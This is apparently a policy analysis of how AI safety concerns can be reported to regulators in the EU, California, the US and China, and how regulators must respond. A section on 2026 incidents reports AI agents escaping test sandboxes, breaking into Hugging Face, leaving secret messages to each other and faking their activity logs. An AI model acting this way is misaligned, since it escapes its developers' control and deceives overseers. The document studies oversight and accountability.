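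The Commission's channel covers only three articles, but the right to complain is broader. According to the text in Holistic AI's *Article 89*, a downstream provider may allege an infringement of "this Regulation". If a firm learned that its supplier never notified the Commission of a large training run, as Article 52 requires, the firm could argue that it has a right to complain, but the channel doesn't cover that article.

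Article 89 requires a complaint to be "duly reasoned". The firm must give a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why it thinks the developer infringed them. It must also include anything else it considers relevant, such as information it gathered itself. The European Commission also wants the firm to explain why it counts as a downstream provider, and encourages it to submit supporting documents.

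Explaining how the developer breached its duties is likely to be the hardest part of a complaint. If a firm finds that a model will describe how to make a nerve agent when a request is slightly reworded, the firm's transcripts show how the model behaves. But the duties in Article 55 concern what the developer did to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The firm would have to connect the model's behaviour to the developer's conduct, for instance by showing that the developer had published a description of a safeguard that plainly doesn't work.

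A downstream provider has to sign the complaint form and email it with its identification and contact details. As with the Complaint Tool, the Commission says it needs these details to handle the complaint. Only downstream providers have the right to file this type of complaint, so officials could hardly check whether an anonymous complainant was eligible.

A named complaint may also reach the developer. PPC Land reports that, under the channel's privacy statement, the parties concerned can access the file to defend themselves, and the documents they obtain may contain personal data. Other Commission departments, national authorities and outside experts may receive information from the file too. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case, then transfers the file to its historical archives.

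A small firm may therefore have to accuse the supplier its whole product depends on, and the Commission's promise of confidentiality may not stop the supplier from finding out. PPC Land expects this to affect how often firms use the channel, which seems right. Someone at the firm who wanted to stay anonymous could try the Whistleblower Tool, but might have to persuade the AI Office that being a customer counts as a professional connection.

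### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also warn the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which is a formal, reasoned warning. The European Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and most members work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Members can't be employees of an AI provider.

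Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that the model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel could therefore use the second ground against a developer that had not disclosed a very large model. Neither ground requires the panel to show that anyone has broken the law.

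The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must approve it. The alert must give a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it. The Office can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or request safety measures, or it can close the alert without doing any of these. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks don't begin until it receives the answer.

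To gather evidence, the expert leading a task for the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if a third of the panel's members approve, though the AI Office may refuse. The chair may also ask the panel's secretariat to organise a hearing with outside parties if three members want one. The Commission publishes the hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hearing would suit a researcher with publishable results much better than an employee with confidential information.

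The panel does not appear to have sent an alert yet. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It later contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. An alert would have added little, since the Office already knew about the incidents. When the panel met again on 23 November, it was still working out the scope of its first tasks.

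Members of the public have no right to an alert. The Commission publishes the panel members' names, so a researcher can write to one of them, but that member would need to persuade at least 30 colleagues before the panel could send an alert.

### Whom an insider can tell in California

SB 53 gives legal protection to certain employees who report concerns, mainly those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to METR, they can report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority over risk management. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk.

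Any employee in California can report a violation of SB 53 to the police or another public agency, to their own manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. METR's examples of violations are false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of the developer's published safety policy. The employee's job matters when a company does something dangerous but lawful. A member of the risk team can report it to the Attorney General under SB 53, but an engineer on another team would generally have to identify a law that the company may have broken.

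A large frontier developer must also have an internal process for its risk staff to report anonymously. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which was added by SB 53, requires the company to give the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

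On paper, monthly updates are more generous than the AI Office's promise of feedback within three months, but they come from the company accused of wrongdoing. The company also needs a way to reach someone who reports anonymously, such as an inbox like the AI Office's. Employees don't have to try the internal process first, because the law treats the Attorney General as an alternative.

It isn't clear whether the Attorney General has a dedicated form for these reports. In 2025, AIWI expected the office to introduce a whistleblower channel for SB 53. METR's guide, updated in July 2026, points insiders to the EU's tool and a hotline in Illinois but names no Californian equivalent. An insider may have to contact the office directly, and both METR and AIWI recommend talking to a lawyer first. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to produce yearly aggregated information about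 reports from risk staff, which should eventually provide some data on how many people use this route.

Illinois will have similar rules once SB 315 takes effect. Its list of recipients for insiders' reports also includes the state's emergency management agency. The agency receives developers' incident reports, so its officials would know whether a company had reported an incident.

### Federal routes in the United States

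SB 53 allows reports to "a federal authority", but no federal agency appears to run a channel built for AI safety. The clearest option is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. According to AIWI, AI insiders may qualify for the programme's protection if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders.

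The SEC's whistleblower programme is useful for only some safety problems, because it exists to protect investors. An engineer could report a company that told investors it had fixed a dangerous flaw when it hadn't, but would have a much weaker case if they knew only that the model was dangerous. An insider who reports to the AI Office doesn't automatically lose SEC protection, but would have to follow the SEC's procedure separately.

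Insiders can also write to members of Congress or to another agency whose rules the company may have broken. Those recipients may take a report seriously, but they may not have anyone who can judge whether a safety test was adequate.

Three federal proposals could improve this by giving insiders an obvious federal authority to approach, one that would fit SB 53's list of recipients. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's December 2026 comparison of the bills. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so an engineer might be able to raise a concern with an official in the same building. None of the three has become law, and it is unclear whether any would create a dedicated reporting channel for insiders.

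### One safety failure, three possible reporters

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco tests a new model and finds that it gives detailed help with making a biological weapon if the request is simply reworded. The company releases the model in California and the EU without fixing the problem, and claims in the accompanying safety report that the safeguards held. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the flaw to cause harm.

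An engineer on the developer's risk team has the test results. A Dutch software firm that has built a laboratory assistant on the model discovers the flaw through its own checks. An account manager at the developer then admits that the developer already knew. A university researcher with no professional link to the developer finds the flaw through its public chatbot and hears about the ignored test at a conference.

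| Reporter | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Whistleblower Tool, anonymously if preferred | Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or authorised colleague, or the company's anonymous internal process |
| Software firm | Article 89(2) complaint, in the firm's name | Attorney General's general complaint form |
| Researcher | No formal channel for a breach of the duties on models, but can write to a member of the scientific panel | Attorney General's general complaint form |

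The engineer has the best evidence and the most channels to choose from. In California, the engineer could report the danger itself, but it may be easier to prove that the safety report was false, since the Attorney General can compare it with the test results. The engineer could also send the same documents to the EU's AI Office. But SB 53 doesn't list that office as a recipient, so an engineer who reported only there might lose the protection that comes with a report to the Attorney General.

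The account manager's admission may be more useful to the Dutch firm than its own transcripts, because the admission shows what the developer knew. The firm would be wise to get it in writing before filing, as the developer may say less once it has seen the complaint.

California's public incident portal is unlikely to help any of the three, because the flaw has not led to death or injury and the deception was by the company rather than the model. They also can't rely on the developer to report itself in the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. A bad test result that has not yet caused harm seems even less likely to be reportable.

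The researcher could use the EU's Complaint Tool only by showing that the chatbot broke a rule on AI systems, and a chatbot can give dangerous answers without breaking one. If the developer had hired the researcher to test the model, the researcher would count as a contractor and could use the Whistleblower Tool with the same evidence.

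## What the regulator must do once a report arrives

A full duty to respond has five parts. The authority acknowledges the report, examines the allegation, acts or refuses with reasons, tells the reporter what it did, and faces review by a court or another body if it does nothing. Few channels for reporting AI include all five. The response a reporter can expect often depends more on which channel they used than on how serious the danger is. In the example of the San Francisco developer, the engineer who used the EU's Whistleblower Tool would be promised feedback within three months, but the Dutch firm complaining about the same flaw would get a reference number and no date for feedback.

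### Whether the Whistleblower Directive binds the AI Office

The EU's most detailed rules on handling reports are in Article 11 of the Whistleblower Directive, reprinted in full in the European Union's *External Reporting and Follow-up*. Each member state must designate authorities to receive reports, give them adequate resources and make sure they meet deadlines. According to Pingen, the Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

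Article 11 places duties on member states but none on the European Commission or its AI Office. According to the Directive's preamble, the Directive should not affect the Commission's own reporting channels, but people who use them should have the same minimum protection as other whistleblowers.

Article 11 of the Directive is better read as binding national authorities only. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to a new subject but does not change who owes the duties in it. The argument for binding the AI Office as well is that Article 87 applies the Directive to reports of infringements without distinguishing between the Office and national authorities, and that the Office's channel did not exist when legislators wrote the Directive's preamble in 2019.

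The AI Office has promised whistleblowers much the same treatment as the Directive requires. AIWI calls the Office's adoption of the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntary, and the deadlines seem to be voluntary too. EU courts have sometimes held institutions to rules they published for themselves, so the promise may have some legal weight. The Commission could still rewrite its policy without asking the European Parliament, which it could not do with a directive.

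### Acknowledging a report

A national authority must acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven days, unless the whistleblower asked it not to or it reasonably believes that a reply could reveal the whistleblower's identity. A reply might do that if, for example, the whistleblower wrote from a work address.

The AI Office gives itself seven working days to acknowledge a report, so its reply may arrive a couple of days later than a national authority's. The reference number from the public Complaint Tool proves that a complaint arrived, but not that an official has read it. Article 85 of the AI Act does not require an acknowledgement.

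California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, but sets no deadline for the state's emergency office to answer a member of the public who reports one.

### Examining the allegation

Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, national authorities must "diligently follow up" on whistleblowers' reports. According to its preamble, this includes assessing whether the allegations are accurate and dealing with any breach, for instance through an investigation or prosecution. An authority that lacks the power to deal with the breach must pass the report securely to one that has it, and tell the whistleblower without delay. An official who receives a report meant for a colleague must forward it unchanged and keep the whistleblower's identity secret.

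The duty is much weaker for ordinary complaints under the AI Act. Article 85, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires only that complaints be "taken into account" in market surveillance, in line with Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Under Article 11 of that regulation, authorities decide which products to check based on risk, and must consider consumer complaints among other factors. They must also have procedures for following up on complaints, but the regulation does not set a deadline or require a reply. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also says only that authorities take complaints into account.

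An authority could therefore add a complaint about a recruitment tool to a file on recruitment software and use the file to plan next year's inspections. It would probably have complied with the law even if it never looked at the tool.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives complainants more. It requires the data protection authority to investigate a complaint to the extent appropriate and inform the complainant of its progress and outcome, but it helps only people whose own personal data is at issue. For example, someone can use it to complain that a chatbot invents criminal convictions for them, but not that it explains how to make a nerve agent.

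The regulators on the official list of recipients under Britain's whistleblowing law must publish a yearly report on the disclosures they received and the action they took, but the law does not oblige them to investigate.

Chinese deadlines depend on the regulator. Under procedural rules from 2021, a market regulator has 15 working days after receiving a report to check it and decide whether to open a case, and can extend this by another 15. Market regulators handle matters such as false advertising, so they could take a report that a company had lied about what its AI product could do. Missing filings are handled by the internet regulator, whose procedural rules, in force since June 2023, require officials to deal with reports promptly. The Model AI Law would set the same loose standard for reports of unlicensed AI. China's general law on administrative penalties gives an authority 90 days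 to decide on a penalty, but the period starts when officials open a case, and a report can wait a long time before then.

### Acting or refusing with reasons

Under the Whistleblower Directive, member states may let their authorities close a case if the breach is "clearly minor", or if a report repeats an earlier one without meaningful new information. The authority must first assess the matter, and it must tell the reporter why it closed the case.

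The exception for minor breaches could matter a good deal for AI. The preamble to the EU Whistleblower Directive mentions breaches of "ancillary provisions", such as documentation and notification obligations, among the reports that burden authorities. Much of what the AI Act requires of model developers is documentation and notification. An official might see a missing notification of a very large training run as paperwork, although it may be the only sign that a dangerous model exists. Article 11 of the directive allows closure only for clearly minor breaches, so a reporter could answer that the missing document concerns a serious risk. It would be sensible to explain that risk in the original report.

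The European Commission has wide discretion over general-purpose models. Under Article 5 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it "may" open proceedings that could lead to a fine, and it can use its other powers before doing so. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act.

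A downstream provider has one procedural right here. If its complaint led the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must let it give its views before closing the proceedings without a decision against the developer. The regulation does not provide for such a hearing if the Commission never opens proceedings.

The accused developer is better placed than the complainant. It gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission must acknowledge its answer in writing without delay. The imbalance is reasonable because the developer may have to pay a large fine, but acknowledging a complaint would take the Commission no more work than acknowledging the developer's answer.

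### Telling the reporter

Under the Directive, an authority must give feedback within a reasonable time of no more than three months, or six in justified cases. Feedback means telling the whistleblower what the authority has done or plans to do, and why. The authority must also communicate the final outcome of any investigation, but national law sets the procedure, and there is no common deadline. A whistleblower may therefore hear within months that officials have opened an investigation, then wait years for the result.

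National authorities must publish their procedures, including how long feedback takes and what it will contain. The AI Office's pages give less detail. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an inbox where reporters can follow their case, but it doesn't include the promise of feedback within three months, which appears elsewhere.

People who use the Complaint Tool will hear if their complaint is outside the Office's remit. The European Commission's page on the tool includes no promise of further news if the complaint is within the remit.

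In China, measures on complaints to market regulators that took effect in 2020 gave people who reported under their real names the right to be told within five working days whether officials had opened a case. The internet regulator's rules also provide for telling named reporters when officials decline to open a case. Neither set of rules gives anonymous reporters a comparable right. Ministries revise such measures fairly often, so the five-day period may have changed.

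### When the authority does nothing

GDPR complainants have the strongest remedy. Under Article 77, a person can complain to a data protection authority, and under Article 78 they can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint or does not tell them about its progress or outcome within three months.

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened this right in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Two people had complained that SCHUFA kept records of their discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register did. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected their complaints. It argued that a complaint was like a petition, so judges should check little more than whether the authority had dealt with it. The Court disagreed and held that national courts must be able to fully review the substance of the authority's decision.

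In its Land Hessen judgment of September 2024, the Court held that an authority need not impose a fine or other corrective measure for a breach if none is needed to put things right. Complainants are therefore entitled to a proper examination of their complaint, but they cannot insist that the authority punish the breach. In that case, a savings bank employee had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, and the Hesse authority decided not to take action against the bank.

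British law still has the three-month rule, but in a weaker form. A tribunal can order the data protection regulator to take appropriate steps to respond to a complaint or to report on progress. But in the 2023 Delo case, the Court of Appeal held that the regulator does not have to reach a firm conclusion on whether each complaint is justified.

Article 85 of the AI Act contains no equivalent of Article 78 of the GDPR. It preserves other remedies, so a complainant might be able to sue a national authority that doesn't respond under that country's general administrative law. They would first have to show that the authority owed them a decision, which is difficult because Article 85 says that complaints are to be "taken into account". The Hesse authority argued unsuccessfully under the GDPR that a complaint is only a petition, but that argument might well succeed under the AI Act.

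If the AI Office does not respond, the most practical remedy is the European Ombudsman, who examines poor administration by EU institutions. PPC Land notes that the privacy statement for downstream complaints provides for sending files to the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission, and only EU citizens and people and organisations based in the EU can complain. An American engineer in California can use the Whistleblower Tool but cannot complain to the Ombudsman if it fails. The EU treaties also allow legal action against an institution that fails to act, but an individual can bring a case only if the institution failed to issue a legal act that it was required to address to them. That is hard to show for someone who only asked it to investigate another party.

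Under Article 15 of the Directive, whistleblowers can publish the information and remain eligible for protection if they reported it to an authority and no appropriate action followed within the three- or six-month feedback deadline. The deadline therefore gives officials a reason to act before the whistleblower goes public.

Chinese courts can hear some cases about regulators' inaction. In a guiding case about telephone charges, a consumer reported a company to protect his own rights, and the authority's reply did not tell him how it had dealt with the report. The Supreme People's Court accepted that he could sue over the reply. A person who reports an unfiled chatbot out of concern for the public probably lacks standing to sue.

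### American agencies' freedom not to act

Federal agencies in the United States have far more freedom to ignore a report. In the leading case, Heckler v. Chaney, prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection because the agency had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and in 1985 the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

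The Court's main reason was that judges are badly placed to make the practical choices involved in enforcement. An agency has to judge whether a breach probably occurred, whether it is likely to win, how the case fits its policies and whether it has the staff. The Court also noted that an agency that refuses to act generally does not use its coercive power over anybody.

Congress can override the presumption with a law that tells an agency when it must enforce. The Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. Neither possibility would help someone whose single report about an AI company went unanswered.

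In a later case, Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004), environmental groups wanted a court to make a federal agency protect wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. In an AI law, a duty to supervise AI safely would be too general for a court to enforce. A duty to answer each report in writing within 30 days could be specific enough, although the court could order only an answer, and the agency could still decline to act on the report.

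These cases concern federal agencies, but people who file reports in California face a similar difficulty. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. A state court can order an official to carry out a duty that leaves the official no choice, but it will not normally tell the Attorney General whom to sue. The Midas Project therefore had no obvious way to make the Attorney General's office rule on its allegations against OpenAI.

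### How the US nuclear regulator handles safety allegations

An agency with this much legal freedom can still bind itself to a careful procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has handled safety allegations for decades under an internal policy called Management Directive 8.8. The NRC defines an allegation as an unverified claim that something is wrong or inadequate in an activity it regulates. A worker or a member of the public can make one by telephone, in writing or in conversation with an inspector at the plant.

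Suppose an electrician reports that a contractor signed off cable inspections that never took place. The NRC's procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff record the allegation and pass it to an allegation coordinator.
2. A review board of managers and technical staff meets, normally within 30 days, to assess how much the problem matters for safety and decide how to look into it. If the danger may be immediate, the board meets sooner.
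3. The NRC sends the electrician a letter within 30 days that sets out the concerns as its staff understood them.
4. Staff inspect the cables, review records or ask the plant's operator to investigate and report back. If someone may have falsified records deliberately, the NRC's own investigators can take over.
5. If the work takes longer than six months, the NRC writes with an update, and does so again about every six months.
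6. A closing letter goes through each concern, explains how the NRC evaluated it and gives the conclusion.

The letter in step 3 takes little effort to write and is more useful than a reference number because it restates the concern. If the electrician reported missing inspections in one building and the official wrote down another, the electrician has a chance to correct the mistake before anyone inspects the wrong building. Similar mistakes seem likely with AI, where the danger may depend on which version of a model a company tested and which safeguards were switched on.

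Asking the operator to investigate itself is the most questionable part of the procedure. It saves inspectors' time, and the operator knows the plant. But it warns the company, and the questions may suggest who raised the concern. The NRC considers these risks before choosing this method and does its own review of the operator's answer. An AI regulator would probably need to be more cautious, because an AI company can delete a test log much faster than a plant operator can replace cables.

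If the closing letter does not satisfy the electrician, they can write back with reasons, or complain to the NRC's inspector general about how staff handled the case. Anyone can also file a formal petition under section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations, asking it to suspend a licence or take other action. Within a "reasonable time", the responsible official must start a proceeding or explain in writing why not. The five commissioners can review a refusal on their own initiative but do not accept requests to do so, and courts have generally applied Heckler to such refusals, so a petitioner cannot count on an appeal.

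The procedure works partly because the NRC issues the licences. It already knows every plant, has inspectors on site and can threaten to withdraw an operator's permission to run. No AI regulator in the EU or the United States has all of these advantages.

### One report under different rules

The table shows what would happen to a report sent on Monday 1 March 2027, assuming the sender was eligible to use each channel and the authority took all the time allowed. For China, it shows a report made under the sender's real name.

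| Recipient | First reply | Later dates | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority, under the Whistleblower Directive | Acknowledgement by 8 March | Feedback by 1 June, or 1 September in justified cases | Remedies under national law; possible protected publication |
| AI Office, Whistleblower Tool | Confirmation by 10 March; decision on competence by 19 March | Feedback by 1 June, or 1 September in exceptional cases | European Ombudsman, for people in the EU and EU citizens |
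| AI Office, Complaint Tool | Reference number after submission | None | European Ombudsman |
| AI Office, channel for downstream providers | Reference number after submission | No date; a chance to comment before the Commission closes proceedings that the complaint prompted | European Ombudsman |
| EU data protection authority | No fixed date | Progress or outcome by 1 June | Court action after 1 June |
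| Chinese market regulator | No separate acknowledgement | Decision on opening a case by 22 March, or 13 April if extended; news of it within five working days | Court action, if the reporter's own rights are at stake |
| Chinese internet regulator | No fixed date | Penalty decision within 90 days of opening a case, with possible extensions | Court action, if the reporter's own rights are at stake |
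| US nuclear regulator | Letter restating the concern by 31 March | Update around 1 September if the case is still open | Inspector general |
| California's incident portal or Attorney General | No fixed date | None | No general way to compel an investigation |

The rows for the AI Office differ the most, and the reason is the least obvious, since the same officials might read all three reports and the evidence in them might be identical.

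### How authorities responded to the escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The authorities' response gives some idea of how they use their discretion, but little idea of how they treat people who report problems, because the main cases did not begin with a complaint or a whistleblower's report.

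On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account of a break-in to its systems, though it did not yet know whose AI agents were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI said on 21 July that two of its models had carried out the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026)). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, traces public knowledge of the incidents to disclosures by AI companies, the firms they breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. None of these sources mentions insiders contacting an authority, though some may have done so privately.

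California's emergency office decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, told lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

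This position is easy to defend for the kinds of incident that require death, injury or catastrophic harm. It is harder to defend for the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

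The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and KQED treats that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack. The state would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after Snow had given his view, so the emergency office had good reason to look at the question again, but its later statement to Mission Local gives no sign that it did.

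OpenAI now wants a stronger law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of the escapes triggered SB 53. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would end most of the argument about thresholds, but officials would have many more reports to read.

The threshold decided only whether OpenAI had to report, so other officials could still act. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced that a coalition of 15 states had demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. California's own attorney general opened the investigation that led to November's lawsuit. Discretion also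 allows an American attorney general who wants to act to start from a news story.

### The European Commission's slower route

The Commission learned of the Hugging Face attack when OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed the requests in mid-October.

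On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. So the evidence for the plan comes from unnamed sources, and the Commission has not announced any proceedings.

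Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the lab incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the main difficulty is whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

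The Commission has a reasonable case, at least against OpenAI. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. One of the models in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguished from a more capable "pre-release model" that also took part. The exemption applies less clearly to a model already on the market. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did the important work, or that a break-in at one company is not a systemic risk. The Commission would need OpenAI's internal records to answer the first argument.

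If the Commission opens proceedings in December, it will do so about five months after OpenAI's public disclosure. That is not especially slow for a complicated case under a new law, and the Office could not fine anyone until 2 August. But five months is long enough for a developer to train and release a successor, which matters to the people most worried about the models.

### Deadlines and a regulator's priorities

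The best argument for strict deadlines is that people stop reporting if they expect no response. The European Union says doubt that reporting works is one of the main factors that discourage whistleblowers. A deadline also lets the reporter decide when to try another authority, find a lawyer or go public.

An office with a few investigators may receive hundreds of reports, including one about a model that helps people make weapons. If every report has the same deadline, officials may spend the week answering the easy ones, close difficult cases too early, or send letters that meet the deadline but contain no useful information. Early feedback can also do harm, because someone who filed a report and learns that an inspection is coming might tell a colleague.

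Article 11 partly addresses this problem by letting member states allow authorities to handle serious breaches first when many reports arrive. The three- or six-month limit on feedback still applies to the rest. The authority can choose what to investigate and in what order, but it must tell everyone who reported the status of their case. The Land Hessen judgment allows similar freedom over penalties. Letting authorities set priorities while requiring them to give feedback seems the right compromise, since a short letter saying that a case is waiting takes little time away from an investigation.

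However, three months is too long as the only deadline for a dangerous model, because a developer could finish a training run and release the result before the reporter heard anything. The AI Office promises to decide within 14 working days whether a case falls within its remit, but that decision does not establish whether the case is urgent. The NRC's practice of convening a review board early when danger may be immediate is a better example to follow. An AI regulator could commit to an initial check for possible danger within a few days and keep the slower deadlines for everything else.

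The Hugging Face case suggests what a feedback deadline would have achieved. If an OpenAI employee had used the Whistleblower Tool on the day of the company's disclosure, the AI Office would have owed them feedback by 21 October. The office had sent its requests for information by then, so it could have told the employee that it was pursuing the matter and asked through the inbox which records to request next.

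## Sorting reports and dealing with false ones

An early check for danger only works if officials can tell, before investigating, which reports need it. AI regulators seem to have published little about how they choose these reports. Sensible criteria are how bad the alleged harm is, how soon it could happen, how precise the report is, whether anyone else supports it, and how the person who made it got the information.

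### Choosing what to examine first

To rate a report's severity and urgency, a regulator assumes the report is true. A model that helps people make weapons is a severe problem, and the report is also urgent if the company plans to release the model next week or deletes its test logs every month. A false statement in a two-year-old safety report may be severe without being urgent.

To judge whether a report is true, officials can consider how specific it is, whether other sources corroborate it and what access the reporter had to the information. A report that names the model version, the date of a failed test and the folder with the results gives officials details they can check, while "the company ignores safety" does not. Someone who ran the test is a better source than someone who only heard about it, and three colleagues who all heard about it from the same person count as one source.

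Regulators can rank reports better by multiplying the alleged harm by the chance that the report is true than by adding points for each. Adding points could place a well-documented trivial breach above a plausible report of something terrible. For example, a 10% chance that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent deserves attention before a confirmed case of a missing label.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the few written tests for sorting reports. The test is designed for reports by AI agents about the companies that make or deploy them, but most of it could apply to reports by people. The reporter must have had privileged access to the information and must allege non-trivial wrongdoing. The claim must make sense and not contradict highly reliable evidence, such as logs. The reporter must also use the company's internal compliance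 channel first, unless the matter is urgent.

These conditions would be too strict as a filter for human reports. The access condition would exclude Hugging Face, which knew about the attack on its systems only because it was the victim. Treating logs as reliable is also risky when the accused company keeps them, and in that attack the AI agents had faked some of their own logs. It seems better to use the conditions to rank reports than to reject any report that fails one.

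Accusations that seem to corroborate one another can still be weak evidence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models offenders who can commit several offences and witnesses who risk retaliation. In the model, if the punishment is severe and a court combines all the accusations to decide whether the defendant probably committed at least one offence, the accusations can become almost worthless as evidence. The model concerns convictions, so a regulator can still treat five vague complaints about one developer as a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't treat them as proof if none holds up alone.

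### Why a report that passes the first screen may still be wrong

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports in a year, of which 50 are true. The other 950 include honest mistakes and complaints about lawful conduct as well as lies. A first screen passes 90% of the true reports and 20% of the rest.

| | True | Untrue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the screen | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Fail the screen | 5 | 760 | 765 |
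| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 235 reports that pass are true (about 19%), because untrue reports outnumber true ones by 19 to one at the start and a fifth of the untrue ones pass. The screen is still quite good, since it raises the chance that a report is true from 5% to 19%.

A single report that has passed the screen therefore justifies asking the reporter a question or requesting a document, but rarely a public accusation. If the regulator ordered a product off the market after each of the 235 reports, it would be wrong 190 times.

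More checks help if they use new evidence. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about 41 true reports and 38 untrue ones, so just over half would be true. After a third such check, about 83% would be true. But each check also discards a tenth of the true reports that reach it, so only about 36 of the original 50 would remain after three. A regulator should keep the reports it closes so it can reopen one if someone else later describes the same problem.

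The result also depends heavily on who uses the channel. If 300 of the 1,000 reports were true, as might happen in a channel for insiders, about 66% of those that passed the same screen would be true. Nobody seems to have measured what share of reports about AI are true, so a regulator would have to estimate it from its own closed cases.

### Why some checks should happen without a report

If a regulator acts on every good report and does nothing otherwise, it puts whistleblowers at risk, because any company it inspects can infer that somebody has talked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study this as a game between a regulator, a company that may misbehave and an employee who may report it. The regulator can't verify the report. The company doesn't see the report, but it sees whether the regulator intervenes, and it can credibly threaten to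 punish the employee if the regulator does.

If inspectors come only after a report, the company can threaten to dismiss the employee whenever there is an inspection. The employee can then be sure of keeping the job only by staying silent. If the threat works, there are no reports or inspections, so the company doesn't have to carry it out. A regulator whose inspections depend too closely on reports can therefore end up receiving none.

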